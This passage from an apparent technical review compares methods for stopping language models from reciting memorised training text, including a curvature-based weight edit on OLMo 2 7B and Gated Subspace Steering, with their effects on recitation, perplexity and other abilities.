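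Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens. In layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer OLMo 2 7B, they kept only the directions that account for 60% of the total curvature. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, it fell to 16.1%, compared with 60% for a method trained on a list of passages to forget. The edit needs no such list, although Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to choose the layers. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

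The edit didn't affect all abilities equally:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives and hardly changed on countries' largest cities. The removed directions evidently hold more than recited passages, so a developer who used this edit to stop a model reciting novels would also make it worse at arithmetic.

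The results also do not show that the passages are stored in layers 23 to 25. A simpler edit to only layer 21, which ignores curvature and removes the weakest components of the layer's weight matrices, cut recitation to 3.0% at about the same perplexity. Merullo and colleagues describe memorisation as "likely highly distributed".

### One place or many

The best evidence that memorised text is stored in specific parts of a model is that small interventions can stop the model from reciting it. Lasy and colleagues needed to intervene on 14 connections, and Merullo and colleagues changed three layers. If a passage depended equally on the entire network, such limited changes should have had little effect.

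The opposing view comes mainly from Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts (2024). As Dentan and colleagues summarise it, certain phrases in the prompt act as triggers, which the model's lower layers use to encode some of the important upcoming tokens. The model fills in the rest with its ordinary ability to write. On this account, no single place holds the whole passage, and removing everything that contributes would damage the model's general use of language. The loss of arithmetic and rare facts after Merullo and colleagues' edit is consistent with this, although the edit preserved logical reasoning well.

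Lasy and colleagues found recitation easy to stop, which directly conflicts with an earlier finding by Stoehr and colleagues. In that study, memorised passages were harder to disrupt than ordinary ones, even when the researchers changed the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Lasy and colleagues explain the conflict by saying that their own method acts on the trigger for recitation, while the earlier one acts on the storage of the text. No experiment has yet tested both methods on the same model and passages.

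The studies also point to different layers. Stoehr and colleagues found that memorised paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers, while Merchant and Levy found that gradients peak in the middle layers. Dentan and colleagues associate the middle layers with text the model hasn't memorised. Some of these differences may come from the kind of content, since Merchant and Levy link their peak to stored facts and the other two teams studied verbatim passages.

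The evidence for a local trigger is stronger than the evidence for local storage. Blocking a recitation at one part of the network shows only that the recitation passes through that part. A better test of storage would be to transplant the part into a model that never saw the text and check whether that model can recite it. The closest experiment so far is Lasy and colleagues' attempt to induce recitation, which worked poorly on new kinds of text.

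Logit methods don't depend on knowing which layers or weights carry memorised text, because every recited token has to pass through the logits. But not knowing where a passage is stored makes it hard to verify that it has been removed, because an auditor who finds no trace of it in one part of the model can't rule out the others.

### Gated Subspace Steering

Zhang and colleagues use ω to decide where to intervene inside the model. Their method, Gated Subspace Steering, changes the activations at one chosen layer and leaves the weights as they are:

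1. Before the model goes into use, the software computes ω for a set of training passages and separates the positions where it is positive from the rest.
2. It uses the activations and gradients at these positions to calculate two directions. The probe is a direction along which activations tend to be large where ω is positive. The steer is the direction in which a change most reduces the probability of the memorised tokens.
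3. During generation, the software measures how far the current activation extends along the probe. This is the probe response.
4. If the response exceeds a threshold, the software subtracts a multiple of the steer. Otherwise, it leaves the activation alone.

In the basic version, the correction is

new activation = activation − β × probe response × steer

where β is the steering strength. The threshold is usually set so that about 10% of the tokens in a calibration text exceed it. The reference model is needed only in the first step, so the method adds almost no computation during generation, whereas Divergence Decoding has to run two auxiliary models at every token.

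The token signal does contribute to the result. On a small model trained to do arithmetic, which recited 34.6% of its planted sequences, choosing the positions at random reduced this only to 18.4%. Choosing them by ω reduced it to zero. On larger models, the results varied:

| Model and memorised text | Exact reproduction, before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, training passages | 89.3% → 7.0% | Perplexity 19.5 → 29.2 |
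| Pythia 2.8B, training passages | 52.9% → 6.9% | Perplexity 21.8 → 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths answers | 99.7% → 53.8% | Maths accuracy 98.2% → 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical texts | 91.3% → 2.7% | Perplexity 1.1 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, invented personal records, eight copies each | 100% → 84% | Maths accuracy 60.0% → 47.3% |

The method suppresses most of Pythia's recitation but greatly increases perplexity. It does little to protect the personal records that appeared most often in the training data, which are the ones an attacker could extract most easily.

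A weak correction can also turn exact copies into near-copies, as MemFree does. With β = 1 on Pythia 2.8B, exact reproduction fell from 53.5% to 24.8%, while the share of outputs very similar in meaning to the original but not identical rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Stronger corrections reduced both.

Much of the increase in perplexity comes from false alarms. The probe uses only the target model's activations to detect memorised text, and it does this much less well than ω, which uses a reference model. On Pythia 2.8B, the probe triggered at least one correction in 97% of memorised passages but also in 78% of ordinary ones. On Qwen2.5 7B's maths answers, it did so in every passage of both kinds. When Zhang and colleagues allowed corrections only at positions known to be verbatim, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 9.7% of passages, barely more than the 8.5% with the ordinary gate, and perplexity fell from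 24.7 to 22.4.

Nobody has such a list in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tried intervening only when the probe exceeded its threshold at two tokens in a row. This kept most of the suppression on Pythia 2.8B, which reproduced 17.5% of passages instead of 14.2%. On maths questions, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 77.7% to 94.0%, but the model went back to reciting 84.8% of the memorised answers.
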